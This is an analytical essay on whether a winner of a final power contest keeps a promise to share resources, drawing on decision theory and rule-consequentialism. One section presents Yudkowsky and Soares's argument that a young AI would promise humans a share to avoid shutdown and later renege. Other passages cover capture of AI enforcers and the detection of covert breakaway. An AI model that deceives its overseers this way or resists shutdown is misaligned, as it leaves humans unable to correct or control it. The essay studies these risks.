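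One of several other devices Forethought discusses is for the two sides to grow in step, so that neither can ever take everything and each can retaliate if the other pulls ahead. A single final contest then becomes a long series of small ones, and d is no longer zero. This works only if each side can see what the other has and cares enough about the future, and if neither can win by a single act of cheating. On Powell's figures, if fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources, the last condition means that no step should move the odds by more than about 25 percentage points.

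The SALT and START nuclear treaties worked roughly like this, with satellites and on-site inspections to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty went further by limiting defences, so that each side would remain vulnerable to the other. Forethought mentions a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) that applies the idea to AI, with each side keeping the ability to disable the other's most advanced systems.

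Cooperation can be sustained only if the parties don't know in advance which stage will be the last. If they divide the 10,000 units in 100 stages of 100, whoever is stronger in the final stage has nothing to lose by keeping all 100 units. Both sides can foresee this, so neither has anything to gain in stage 99 from a reputation for sharing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier stage. Even if cooperation breaks down, B still has what it received in earlier stages and can use it to defend itself.

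Forethought's main worry about balanced growth is that one side could secretly develop the technology it needs to break away. The preparations may still leave traces. Inspectors might lose access to certain sites, or find that one side is buying far more energy or equipment than its declared projects need. A sudden investment in defences is also a bad sign, because a side that is about to cheat needs protection from retaliation. If none of this is visible until the breakaway has succeeded, the device has failed, and B will have given up its chance to race and gained nothing.

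The parties could also sign for a limited period, perhaps covering only the resources that will be useful in the next 20 years, and then negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

A fixed term limits how much either side can regret, but it gives up most of the insurance, because the new terms will reflect how strong each side has become. Suppose that when the agreement expires, A has a 90% chance of winning a race and can make B a final offer. On the linear view, B will accept anything above 800 units, and on the diminishing view it will accept about 2.5. A permanent agreement would have given it 5,000. Both sides can foresee this, so they may start racing for a better position before the term ends.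 The clearest signs would be a build-up in the last few years and a leading party's sudden reluctance to discuss renewal early.

Each side could instead try to bind itself. Forethought imagines AI systems that would retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand," designed to launch nuclear weapons after an attack had killed the country's leaders, was a crude version, whereas AI systems could respond in proportion to small violations. A could also install a system that would damage A's own resources if A failed to share them as agreed. To deter A, the system would have to leave A with less than the 5,000 units A could have kept by honoring the agreement, so it would need to destroy more than half of what A had won.

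The winner will have a strong reason to look for a way to switch such a system off. If a failed attempt would cost it everything, a linear winner should still try if its chance of success is better than even. A winner with a diminishing view should try only if its chance is above about 92%. B also has to know what A's system does, and Forethought points out that this could be as hard for B to check as A's growth. B would not need such a system if it could tell before signing that its rival was trustworthy. The warning signs are updates that B's inspectors can't examine, backup systems outside the agreement, and tests that A keeps postponing.

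It might be enough for one side to be bound. Kocherlakota shows that if one of two people can commit to future transfers and the other can't, full insurance is possible whenever the uncommitted person receives a large enough share. For rivals who will meet repeatedly, this means that a party with a reliable way to bind itself could make a deal with one that had none, but would have to give it a large enough share. This doesn't help if the unbound party has already won for good, because in Kocherlakota's model the prospect of future transfers is what keeps that party to the agreement.

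In Forethought's example, the United States and China could also build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military force controlled by AI systems that are bound to uphold the agreement. No such force has been feasible so far, because one strong enough to enforce the agreement would be the most valuable thing for either side to capture. Forethought suggests that AI might change this, since the two sides could jointly design the enforcer's motives and, in principle, make them tamper-proof and easy to verify.

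That would be a great achievement, but depending on it would be risky. The enforcer has to stay stronger than whichever side pulls ahead, so it must grow as the winner grows. In effect, the enforcer has then won the contest, and both A and B have to ask whether it has any reason to give them their shares. If its designers made a mistake, nobody is left to correct it. A side that wanted to capture the enforcer gradually would probably start by taking over routine jobs, such as supplying parts, repairing the machines and approving software changes, and would resist any proposal to rotate them.

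Finally, the rivals could merge some of their functions until neither can manage without the other. The early members of what became the European Union gradually combined their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. Forethought also cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib (2025) that major powers develop frontier AI jointly. Merging directly penalizes a breach, because if A wins and cuts B off, A also loses whatever B was providing. If half of A's 10,000 units would be useless without B's cooperation, even a linear A gains nothing by reneging.

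This protection lasts only until A can do B's part of the work itself. If A is planning to break away, it will therefore duplicate shared facilities, train its own people for jobs that B's people do, and stockpile whatever only B can make. Each of these steps could also be innocent, since prudent governments prepare for accidents and shortages. B can propose holding the reserves jointly, and treat a refusal as a reason to keep reserves of its own.

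## Whether being trusted required a policy of keeping

Once A has won and nobody can reach it, threats give it little reason to keep the agreement. But before the contest ended, A needed B to sign rather than race. If B could tell which rivals would keep their word, it would have signed only with those. A policy of keeping is a settled disposition to keep agreements without reconsidering case by case. A could therefore reason that only a party with such a policy would have had the agreement, and that it now has reason to act on that policy.

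### The Foole and the constrained maximizer

Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651). His character the Foole claims that breaking a covenant is reasonable whenever it benefits the person who breaks it. Hobbes replies that nobody survives without allies. Someone who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can join them only if they misjudge him, and he can't reasonably count on that. The reply works well against someone who is still looking for allies but less well against a winner, because if B has already misjudged A, A doesn't need B to do so again.

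David Gauthier built a theory on the same idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasts a straightforward maximizer, which does whatever best serves its aims at each moment, with a constrained maximizer, which keeps mutually beneficial agreements with those it expects to keep them too, even when it would gain by cheating. As Koons (1994) explains, Gauthier's argument for becoming a constrained maximizer requires that everyone do worse if all are unjust than if all are just, and that people be at least "translucent", so that each has a reasonably good chance of telling how the others make decisions.

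In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) retells Hume's story of two neighbours who could help each other harvest their corn, but removes the usual reasons for the man who is helped first to return the favour. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where he won't meet anyone from the district, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Gauthier also makes him a poor liar and his neighbour a good judge of sincerity.

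He would do best to get the help and then leave, but Gauthier points out that he can't choose that as a plan, because to give a sincere assurance he must intend to honour it. The best plan he can choose is to give the assurance and honour it, and Gauthier concludes that this gives him a reason to help when the time comes. The argument also applies to unselfish agents, because Gauthier allows the aim to be that the world should go as well as possible from the agent's own perspective, and a value system can have an aim of that kind.

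*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) assigns figures to a starker case, Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the deal once they arrive, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

If he is the kind of person who pays, he loses $10,990 on average, mostly because of the 1% chance that she wrongly takes him for a liar. If he isn't, he loses $990,000 on average. Because the lift is worth a thousand times what it costs, paying is the better policy as long as she judges correctly slightly more than 50% of the time.

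### How well B has to read A

The sharing agreement is a worse bargain than the lift, so A needs a stronger incentive to be a keeper. Suppose B always believes a keeper and detects a reneger with probability q. If B detects that A would renege, B refuses to sign and they race. B keeps its own agreements, so an undetected reneger gets 10,000 units if it wins and 5,000 if it loses.

| A's policy and what happens | Diminishing view | Linear view |
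|---|---|---|
| Keep: 5,000 units for certain | 3.70 | 5,000 |
| Renege, undetected: even chance of 10,000 or 5,000 | 3.85 | 7,500 |
| Renege, detected: even chance of 8,000 or 1 | 1.95 | about 4,000 |

On the diminishing view, keeping is the better policy if

3.70 > (1 − q) × 3.85 + q × 1.95.

Rearranging gives q > (3.85 − 3.70)/(3.85 − 1.95), or about 0.08, for a cautious party. For a linear party, the same steps give q > (7,500 − 5,000)/(7,500 − 4,000), or about 0.71. A cautious party should therefore be a keeper even if B would catch only one reneger in twelve, while a linear party should be a keeper only if B would catch more than about seven in ten.

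The linear figure is high because a linear party gains less from the agreement. The agreement is worth only 1,000 units more than racing, and A could gain another 2,500 on average by cheating undetected.

Smaller promises need much less detection. If each side promises only 1% of the stock, and that still prevents the race, the thresholds fall to about 0.002 on the diminishing view and 0.05 on the linear view.

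B can also mistake a keeper for a reneger. If it does so 10% of the time, the thresholds for an even split rise to about 0.17 and 0.74. A rival that distrusts everyone equally gives A no reason to be trustworthy, however suspicious it is.

B may also be a reneger. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds to Gauthier's model the risk that a keeper will be exploited after signing with a reneger it has failed to spot. Suppose that A doesn't know what kind of rival it will face, and that either side refuses to sign if it spots a reneger. A party with a diminishing view and a 50% chance of spotting a reneger should be a keeper if at least about 7% of possible rivals are keepers. A linear party with a 90% chance of spotting a reneger would need about 20% of possible rivals to be keepers.

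Franssen accepts much of the improved model but still thinks Gauthier's argument fails to show that constrained maximization is a rational strategic choice. In his view, the argument may apply only to a single actor who joins a population that simply follows rules. That seriously limits its use for rivals of similar sophistication, because B chooses its policy at the same time as A and for the same reasons.

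### A useful disposition and a costly act

A party can use these thresholds to choose a policy before the contest. Once A has won, though, B has already trusted it, and A no longer risks detection. The main objection to Gauthier is that a reason to have had a disposition isn't a reason to act on it.

Parfit (2001) defends this objection in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* with an example from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, seeing that threats won't work on him, prepares to leave. Taking the drug is rational, but while it lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit thinks it absurd to call those acts rational merely because they come from a state that was worth being in.

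Gauthier could reply that insanity is a poor model for keeping one's word. Parfit therefore looks for a principle that would support trustworthiness without also supporting madness, and considers three that Gauthier held or could have held.

Gauthier originally thought it rational to act on any disposition that someone had acquired reasonably believing it would make their life go better. By this standard, A must share if it had good reason to become a keeper. But Parfit imagines two men on a desert island, one of whom makes himself ignore all threats so that the other can't enslave him. In a momentary lapse, the other threatens to blow them both up unless the first man gives him a coconut. Gauthier's principle implied that the first man should refuse and die. Gauthier at first accepted this, then changed his view.

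His revised principle supports acting on a disposition only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made their life go better. The farmer in the harvest story meets this condition when he returns the favour, because he is still better off than if he had harvested alone. A winner that shares may not meet it, because it is left with 5,000 units and could have had about 8,000 if it would also have won the race. It can then say that its trustworthiness turned out to be a mistake.

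The strength of this excuse depends on what A can infer from its victory about the race it avoided. If winning was pure luck, A may still think it had only an even chance in a race, and the agreement looks like a good deal in retrospect. But victory is usually some evidence of strength. A linear winner would be released once it thought its chance of winning a race had been above about 62%, and a winner with a diminishing view once it thought that chance had been above about 95%. One could answer that the agreement protected A even if A turned out not to need the protection. Gauthier's revised principle would have to count that protection as part of how well A's life went.

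Parfit suggests that Gauthier should have moved to a further principle, that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes one's life go better. This principle allows the man on the island to hand over the coconut, but it also allows A to break its promise. Being trustworthy was in A's interests during the negotiations, and may remain so if A will soon need another agreement. After a final victory, being trustworthy only works against A's interests, and A would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to break the promise.

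Parfit reports a more general difficulty raised by Shelly Kagan. Gauthier began with the standard theory of self-interest and argued that it recommends believing his own theory. The two theories are incompatible, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, its recommendation doesn't support Gauthier's. B may not care which theory is true, as long as A believes Gauthier's. But a winner has plenty of time to reconsider its philosophy and a strong incentive to accept Parfit's argument.

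Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, bears on whether A could have formed the intention. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will be in your account by morning, and you can keep it whether or not you drink. You would gladly be ill for a day for $1 million, but you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. Kavka thought that a reasonable person who knew this couldn't form the intention.

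B's trust resembles the billionaire's payment in Kavka's toxin puzzle, because B stops racing in response to what A intends and can't reverse that decision. If Kavka is right, a clear-headed A that cares only about future results can't sincerely promise to share after a final victory. A clear-headed A that gains B's trust with such a promise therefore either deceives B or has reasons beyond future results. B gave up its own chance of winning and may have a claim on A, which would give A such a reason. The toxin puzzle has no equivalent, because not drinking the toxin harms nobody.

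Edward McClennen's answer was resolute choice, which he developed in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want later and rules out any plan it expects to abandon. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because it adopted it, even if it would otherwise prefer to do something else by then. Two resolute parties would share the future, whereas two sophisticated parties would race because they would foresee a breach.

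McClennen thought it odd to call the sophisticated pair more rational when they do worse by their own standards. His critics reply that the comparison only supports being resolute before the contest. Someone who agrees with Parfit will say that A should want to be resolute but should still take the 10,000 units if it can. They disagree because McClennen judges the rationality of a plan as a whole, while Parfit judges each act by what it can still achieve.

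### Deciding as if B were still predicting

Some decision theorists think A's choice is connected to B's trust even after A has won, but in the standard theories it isn't. In causal decision theory, an act's value depends on what it causes, and handing over 5,000 units now can't cause B to have trusted A earlier. In evidential decision theory, an act's value depends on how good it would be to learn that one had done it. A already knows that B trusted it, so all it would learn from having shared is that it was 5,000 units poorer.

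Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed functional decision theory as an alternative. Under this theory, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a procedure that may be represented in more than one place. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if neither affects the other. If B forecast A's conduct by accurately working through how A decides, A's choice and B's forecast are related in the same way. When A imagines reneging, it should therefore also imagine that B had foreseen this and raced.

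Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for paying the driver, all of which apply to sharing. First, followers of the standard theories would bind themselves to pay if they could, and if binding oneself is rational, so is acting predictably as if one had. Second, an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold to avoid learning that he had already reached the city, because knowing this would tempt him not to pay the driver. A functional decision theorist never needs to avoid the truth in this way. Third, and most important in their view, functional decision theorists get more of what they want, because the driver rescues them and leaves the others in the desert.

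Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that this depends on how one measures success. In his example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, just once. Functional decision theory implies that he should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people they expect to refuse. Schwarz thinks this is crazy advice for someone already facing the blackmailer. If we compare only winners that B has already trusted, the one that reneges ends up with 10,000 units and the one that shares with 5,000. Functional decision theorists do better only if we also count the agreements that others would have denied them if they were expected to renege.

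Schwarz grants that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would count those effects. But he would give the agent different values instead of a different decision theory. An agent that cares about others will cooperate without imagining it is influencing anyone's forecast. If B could choose its rival's character, it would probably do better with a rival that cares about keeping its word, because that motive doesn't depend on an argument most philosophers reject.

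The theory also has a gap, which Yudkowsky and Soares admit. They have no satisfactory account of how to work out what would have happened if A's decision procedure had given a different answer. The procedure is a mathematical function, so this is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 did not equal 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares think people manage well enough with rules of thumb, since we can usually notice when someone is predicting us and consider what follows from that.

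The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* treats this gap as fatal. It quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill's example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours depends on what the minus sign means to its users. B's forecast is even harder to classify, because B is not a copy of A and may be a cabinet relying on spies, newspapers and a few conversations at a summit.

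Even supporters of functional decision theory should agree that it doesn't give every winner a reason to keep the agreement. The same essay gives the example of a predictor who guesses what people will do from what their professors believed. Functional decision theorists needn't take such a prediction into account, because it doesn't depend on how they decide. If B trusted A because of A's religion, or because B was tired of fighting, that trust depended little on A's decision procedure, so A could follow the theory after winning and still keep everything.

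Reputation is a less clear case. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) suggests that judging a person by reputation is in many ways similar to modelling how that person decides. A's record of keeping small agreements is good evidence of how it would treat another small agreement, but poor evidence of what it would do with everything at stake and nobody able to punish it. If B's trust was based on that record, it may have been only weakly connected to the decision A now faces.

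Critics of functional decision theory most often use a case about a bomb, which the essay also takes from MacAskill. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100. Long ago, a predictor put the bomb in the left box if she expected you to take the right one. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, and her note says that she expected you to take the right one. Functional decision theory implies that you should take the left box and burn, because agents who would do so almost never find a bomb there.

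The bomb example is much less damaging to the case for sharing. Someone who would take the left box faces the bomb only if the predictor has made an astronomically rare mistake, whereas a keeper wins half the time without anyone having made a mistake. Sharing after a win is a normal part of the keeper's policy, and B has to do it just as often.

### Paying for an outcome that didn't happen

Functional decision theory is closely related to updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that choosing policies can't do worse than choosing acts based on one's observations, because a policy can include reacting to those observations. Choosing acts this way can do worse than choosing policies. According to *Characterising Decision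 Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), an updateless agent that never made a commitment can notice that it would have liked to make one, and act as if it had.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives the best-known test. Omega, an honest and extremely good predictor, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never see Omega again. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, but now that the coin has come up tails, paying just costs you $100.

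A winner's situation is similar in that A would hand over half of the stock because B would have done the same. If A is willing to pay Omega, it has at least as much reason to share with B, to which it made an actual promise. But Nesov's case offers far better terms than the sharing agreement. If there were no race, and B would have shared only if it foresaw that A would, a policy of sharing would be worth 3.70 on the diminishing view and a policy of refusing would be worth 2.00. On the linear view, both would be worth about 5,000. An updateless linear winner's only reason to share is therefore that B would otherwise have raced and wasted resources.

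Commenters on Nesov's post imagined a rival predictor, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Paying is then the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about 33%. Similarly, a winner could have had some rivals that wanted a partner that keeps its promises and others that offered better terms to a partner willing to betray B. A policy of keeping was best only if enough of those A might have dealt with valued that policy.

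*Embedded Agency* (2019), which surveys problems in reasoning about agents that are part of the world they act on, adds that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. Governments and movements can't foresee every situation. A may have decided what to do if it won 10,000 units but had no policy for winning 10 billion. Updateless reasoning would also bind winners to deals that nobody made, which even people who would pay the driver may find hard to accept.

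### Christiano's advice to consequentialists

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested two ways for act consequentialists to become more trustworthy without adopting a fixed rule against breaking promises.

*Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (Christiano 2013) describes a theory that recommends whichever act would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. Suppose a friend has told you a secret. If the theory recommended betraying secrets, your friend wouldn't have confided in you, so it recommends keeping them. By the same reasoning, if it recommended that winners renege, B would have raced. The theory can't defeat itself, because any other recommendation would by definition have had worse consequences. But this reasoning assumes that B knew which theory A followed. If B had never heard of the theory, a different recommendation wouldn't have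 changed what B did.

*Taking integrity literally* quotes a later proposal of Christiano's, which doesn't mention a theory's recommendations. He says that he compares the consequences of his options as usual, but pretends that picking one "causes everyone to know" that he is the kind of person who picks it. When he considers breaking a promise, he also counts the bad effects of the other person having known that he would. In the running example, this amounts to setting q at 1. Reneging is then worth only as much as a race, so A should share on either view.

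Christiano doesn't believe that choices really affect the past. He thinks people base their expectations of him on their experience with him and people like him, on his reputation, and on their attempts to reason about him and read his intentions. Each of these gives him some reason to act with integrity, and acting as if others could see his intentions is a simple way to account for them all. This makes sense for someone who will keep living among other people. But a final winner can fairly object that several of these reasons no longer apply to it, and that B may have had no real insight into how it would decide.

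*Taking integrity literally* makes a different criticism, that a hostile audience can push people into almost anything if they ask themselves what everyone would think of them. Someone considering hiding Anne Frank's family would have to count the disappointment of Nazi neighbours who value loyalty. Christiano's calculation likewise counts the reaction of A's own supporters as well as B's, and those supporters might never have backed a leader they knew would hand half the world to heretics. The essay recommends having principles, because deciding case by case when to cooperate rarely goes well.

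*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two surgeons in a city short of transplant organs. Andrew would never kill a patient for their organs because he finds murder abhorrent. Bob would never do it because he thinks the risk of discovery is too great. Most people would choose Andrew, since Bob might one day decide, perhaps correctly, that nobody would find out. The post suggests that Bob should try to acquire Andrew's aversion, and that the change must be more or less irrevocable for others to rely on it.

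Readers of the post asked why Bob shouldn't just pretend, and how he could prove that he had changed. One answer was that people's motives are somewhat visible. If someone reacts to a lie with anger rather than calculated disapproval, that is weak evidence that they really are averse to lying. B can look for similar evidence in how A talks about old treaties that have become inconvenient. If A's officials discuss breaking them only in terms of what A would gain or lose, A is more like Bob.

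### Readable, partly readable and opaque rivals

If B can read A perfectly, A never gets an agreement that it is committed to breaking. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, by Yudkowsky and Soares on the website of If Anyone Builds It, describes their institute's 2014 research on programs that could read each other's code. The programs played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if written in different languages.

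Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though this seems circular because each needs a proof about the other. The theorem holds that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. The FairBots find that proof and cooperate.

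Another of these programs, PrudentBot, also cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, except for certain "suckers", which it exploits. So B shouldn't be willing to sign with just anyone. If B would have signed no matter what it saw in A, then A gained nothing from having a policy of keeping agreements, however easily B could read that policy.

FairBot's proof covers only the code it reads, so if A can rewrite its decision procedure after it wins, B also needs to know that A won't. A government can likewise replace the officials who meant to share.

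Most people and states are only partly readable. Capraro and Halpern (2016) model players who believe that others may notice if they switch strategies. Someone who decides to cheat may look guilty, for example. Capraro and Halpern use this to explain why people in experiments often cooperate even when cheating would pay them more. The risk of being noticed also matters before an agreement, because a party that privately plans to cheat has to hide the plan from inspectors, allies and its own staff until the contest is over.

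When parties are partly readable, whether a policy of keeping was worthwhile depends on the size of the share and the shape of the winner's values. A government that debates its plans in public and can't keep secrets for long probably faces more than an 8% chance of detection, while a linear movement run by a few disciplined people may well face a chance below 71%. B should be wary of an even split with the movement, but if B had even a modest chance of uncovering a plan to cheat, it could reasonably expect a promise of 1% to be in the movement's interest.

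If A was opaque, B could not tell a keeper from a reneger, and A gained nothing by being a keeper. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would be in B's position if they made a deal with a young AI. The AI would promise humans a large fraction of the universe's resources if they let it grow into a superintelligence instead of shutting it down. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the AI would not keep this promise.

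They argue first that the AI would not value promises for their own sake. Humans evolved a dislike of cheating because reputations mattered in small groups, and a general aversion was easier to evolve than an accurate sense of when cheating is safe. They doubt that training an AI would produce the same shortcut. If training did produce some attachment to promises, they expect it would be a strange one that flourishing human lives would not best satisfy. This is a prediction about how training works, and it is the part of their case that would be undermined if training produced a kinder AI.

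They also argue that the AI would have no practical reason to keep the agreement, because humans can't tell whether it will. They compare humans to someone buying a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of $8,000, the buyer should be at least 80% sure that it works. Being desperate for a car gives the buyer no more reason to think it works, and neither do the salesman's promises. An honest AI would lose from this too, since it couldn't prove that it was different from a dishonest one. Even if it offered tools for reading its mind, humans would have to trust the tools.

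Even a sincere AI may be wrong about what it will later become. Yudkowsky and Soares cautiously compare it to a four-year-old, since few people would feel bound as adults by promises they made at that age. Humans would therefore have to predict what the mature superintelligence would decide, which is much harder than checking whether the young AI is telling the truth.

The running example suggests that this inability matters more than the size of the share. Suppose an AI with a linear view promises humans 1% of everything, and humans will shut it down if they detect that it would renege. If they never shut down a keeper by mistake, keeping is the better policy for the AI once they have more than a 1% chance of detecting a reneger. But if they would shut down 30% of keepers by mistake, they would have to catch at least about 31% of renegers. Shutting down more AIs at random creates no incentive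 to keep promises, so humans have to be better at recognising renegers and willing to refuse the deal when they find one.

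## What the best rules would require of a winner

A policy of keeping agreements benefits a party only if its rivals can detect the policy. Rule-consequentialists, however, think an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. If those rules include a rule of sharing, then on this view A has to share, even if B knew nothing about A's character when B signed.

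The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) distinguishes full rule-consequentialism from a partial version that most consequentialists accept. Partial rule-consequentialists normally decide by rules because people who calculate case by case often lack information, make mistakes in their own favour and may lose one another's trust. But they still think the right act is the one with the best results. After a final victory, a winner who held this view would have plenty of time to calculate and little need for B's trust, so it could reasonably set the rule aside.

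Full rule-consequentialists think the rules determine which acts are wrong. Consequentialists who want promises to bind therefore usually turn to this theory. It lets them justify the practice of promising by its results and still say that people must keep a promise when breaking it would do slightly more good.

### Promises as moves in a practice

*Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955), an influential early version, separates the reasons for having a practice from the reasons for an act within it. If a boy asks why a certain man is in jail, his father will say that the man robbed a bank. If he asks why people put each other in jail at all, his father will talk about protecting the public. Similarly, a judge considers what the defendant did, while a legislator considers the results of having the law.

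Rawls thought promises worked the same way. Promising is useful because it lets people settle the future and coordinate their plans, but only if those who promise give up the right to reconsider the case on its merits. "The promisor is bound because he promised," Rawls wrote. He thought that someone whose only excuse for breaking a promise was that it was best on the whole had misunderstood promising, much as a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion has misunderstood baseball.

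That would be A's excuse too. Rawls did accept other excuses, such as extremely severe consequences or a change in circumstances that everyone had taken for granted. But A's victory isn't such a change, because the agreement was about what would happen when somebody won.

Rawls also tested proposed exceptions by describing the institution that would contain them. Critics had said that a utilitarian would hang an innocent man to deter crime. Rawls imagined an institution called "telishment", whose officials could frame innocent people whenever they thought it would benefit society. Nobody could easily check the officials, and the public wouldn't know whether a convict was guilty, so he thought the institution very unlikely to do any good. The equivalent for A is an agreement under which the winner shares only if it thinks sharing is best. B could have expected almost nothing from such an agreement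 if it lost, so it might well have raced instead.

A could reply that it has stopped being a player and now makes the rules. Rawls considered a similar argument by a son who has secretly promised his dying father something about the family estate. The son might ask whether the practice should let people break secret promises whenever that would be best. Rawls thought the son would see that it shouldn't, because people often want to make such promises and nobody could rely on them if it did. This answer is less convincing for A, which can understand why the practice once needed the rule but believe that it no longer does, since nobody will need another sharing agreement after a final victory.

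Another weakness of the comparison with games is that a batter must accept three strikes only if he wants to play, and he can walk off the field instead. A could likewise admit that it has no excuse for breaking its promise and say that it no longer cares about the practice. A rule-consequentialist then has to explain why it would be wrong for A to leave the practice at that moment.

### Hooker on promises

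Brad Hooker's version of the theory is the most developed account of promising along these lines. As Liberman reports it, an act is wrong if it breaks the best code of rules. The best code is the one that would produce the most wellbeing, with some priority for the worst off, if nearly everyone in each new generation internalized it. To internalize a code is to absorb it so thoroughly that it shapes one's motives. Teaching people to internalize a code takes effort, which counts against codes that are complicated or very demanding.

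Hooker argues that the best code would tell people to keep promises even when doing so benefits nobody. Keeping a promise is often a burden, and people are good at finding excuses to escape burdens. If the code let them break any promise that did no good, they would too often convince themselves that their own promise did no good, and others couldn't rely on them. Hooker also thinks the code should give the other party a right to have the promise kept. A would then owe the 5,000 units to B in particular, even if someone else could use them better.

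Liberman worries that this argument proves too much. People can also convince themselves that a promise rested on false information or conflicts with a more important duty. If the danger of self-serving excuses is enough to rule out one excuse, it might rule out these too, although most people think they are sometimes valid. She suggests that Hooker could allow more excuses and let third parties punish anyone who misuses them. But third parties couldn't punish a final winner, so the best rule for sharing agreements may need to be stricter than the rule for ordinary promises.

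### Whose acceptance counts

The rule discussed so far is one that everybody accepts. In the worked example, A and B both accept it before either knows who will win. The table shows what each can then expect.

| Rule both parties accept | What happens | Diminishing view | Linear view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners share as promised | Both sign and the winner shares | 3.70 | 5,000 |
| Winners share only if that is best at the time | Both foresee a breach and race | 1.95 | about 4,000 |
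| Nobody races, and the winner keeps everything | Chance decides without waste | 2.00 | about 5,000 |

On the diminishing view, sharing is by far the best rule. On the linear view, it beats racing but only ties with a peaceful lottery. The lottery rule works only if both sides refrain from racing when everything depends on who wins, and people would find that restraint hard to learn. If a tenth of the lotteries broke down into races, each party's expectation would fall to about 4,900 units. For a rule-consequentialist with a linear view, the case for sharing therefore depends on sharing being an easier way to keep the peace than a lottery.

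Not everyone has to accept the code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests assuming that about 90% of people do, which leaves room for rules about dealing with the rest. If 90% of possible winners would share, signing is worth about 3.51 to a sharer on the diminishing view and 4,750 on the linear view, both still well above the value of racing.

The result is very different if A considers only its own acceptance of the rule, starting now. Some versions of rule-consequentialism allow different rules for small groups, or even for single people. After a final victory, A may be the only party whose acceptance affects who gets the resources. For a linear winner that places no value on B's use of them, the best rule is then to share only when sharing is best, which is what act consequentialism already requires.

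Hooker's wording doesn't completely settle the matter, because he refers to "each new generation", and no generation born after the victory will face another contest of this kind. A could therefore teach its children to keep every promise except old ones to defeated rivals, with almost no loss of future trust. But the people who signed the agreement were once a new generation too, and if they had learned that exception, B would have expected a breach. The exception does little harm only if A counts its effects from after the agreement has served its purpose.

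A rule-consequentialist has good reasons to refuse to start there. A code for one agent, chosen after everyone else has acted, gives up the generality that distinguished the theory from act consequentialism. Hooker also wants the same code for societies with different existing beliefs, such as Michigan and Mississippi in the 1960s, so that prejudice doesn't affect which rules count as best. It would be odd for him to let a military or commercial victory affect that instead. But these reasons don't apply to a winner that never wanted a general code.

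A winner with a totalizing view might accept the broad test and still try to use it to justify taking everything. By A's values, the best rule for everyone to accept might be "Use all resources for A's aims." If B accepted this too, there would be no race and no waste, and all 10,000 units would go to A's cause. B's attachment to its own aims wouldn't count against the rule, because Hooker's formula leaves out the difficulty of getting people to give up their moral beliefs.

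One answer is that Hooker measures results by everyone's wellbeing, and A has replaced this with its own aims. A second answer applies even if A judges results by its own aims. Some people will always reject A's code, so the code needs a rule for dealing with them. If A taught its followers that promises to unbelievers don't count, unbelievers strong enough to race would do so, and A would lose the benefits of peace. A would therefore have a reason to include a rule for keeping agreements with people who reject its aims, even in a code devoted to those aims.

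### Exceptions for winners

David Lyons argued in 1965 that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism. If keeping everything would do more good in some case, the rule "Share what you promised" seems worse than the same rule with an exception for that case. One can add exceptions until the rule requires whatever has the best results on each occasion, and it then has no advantage over calculating the results directly.

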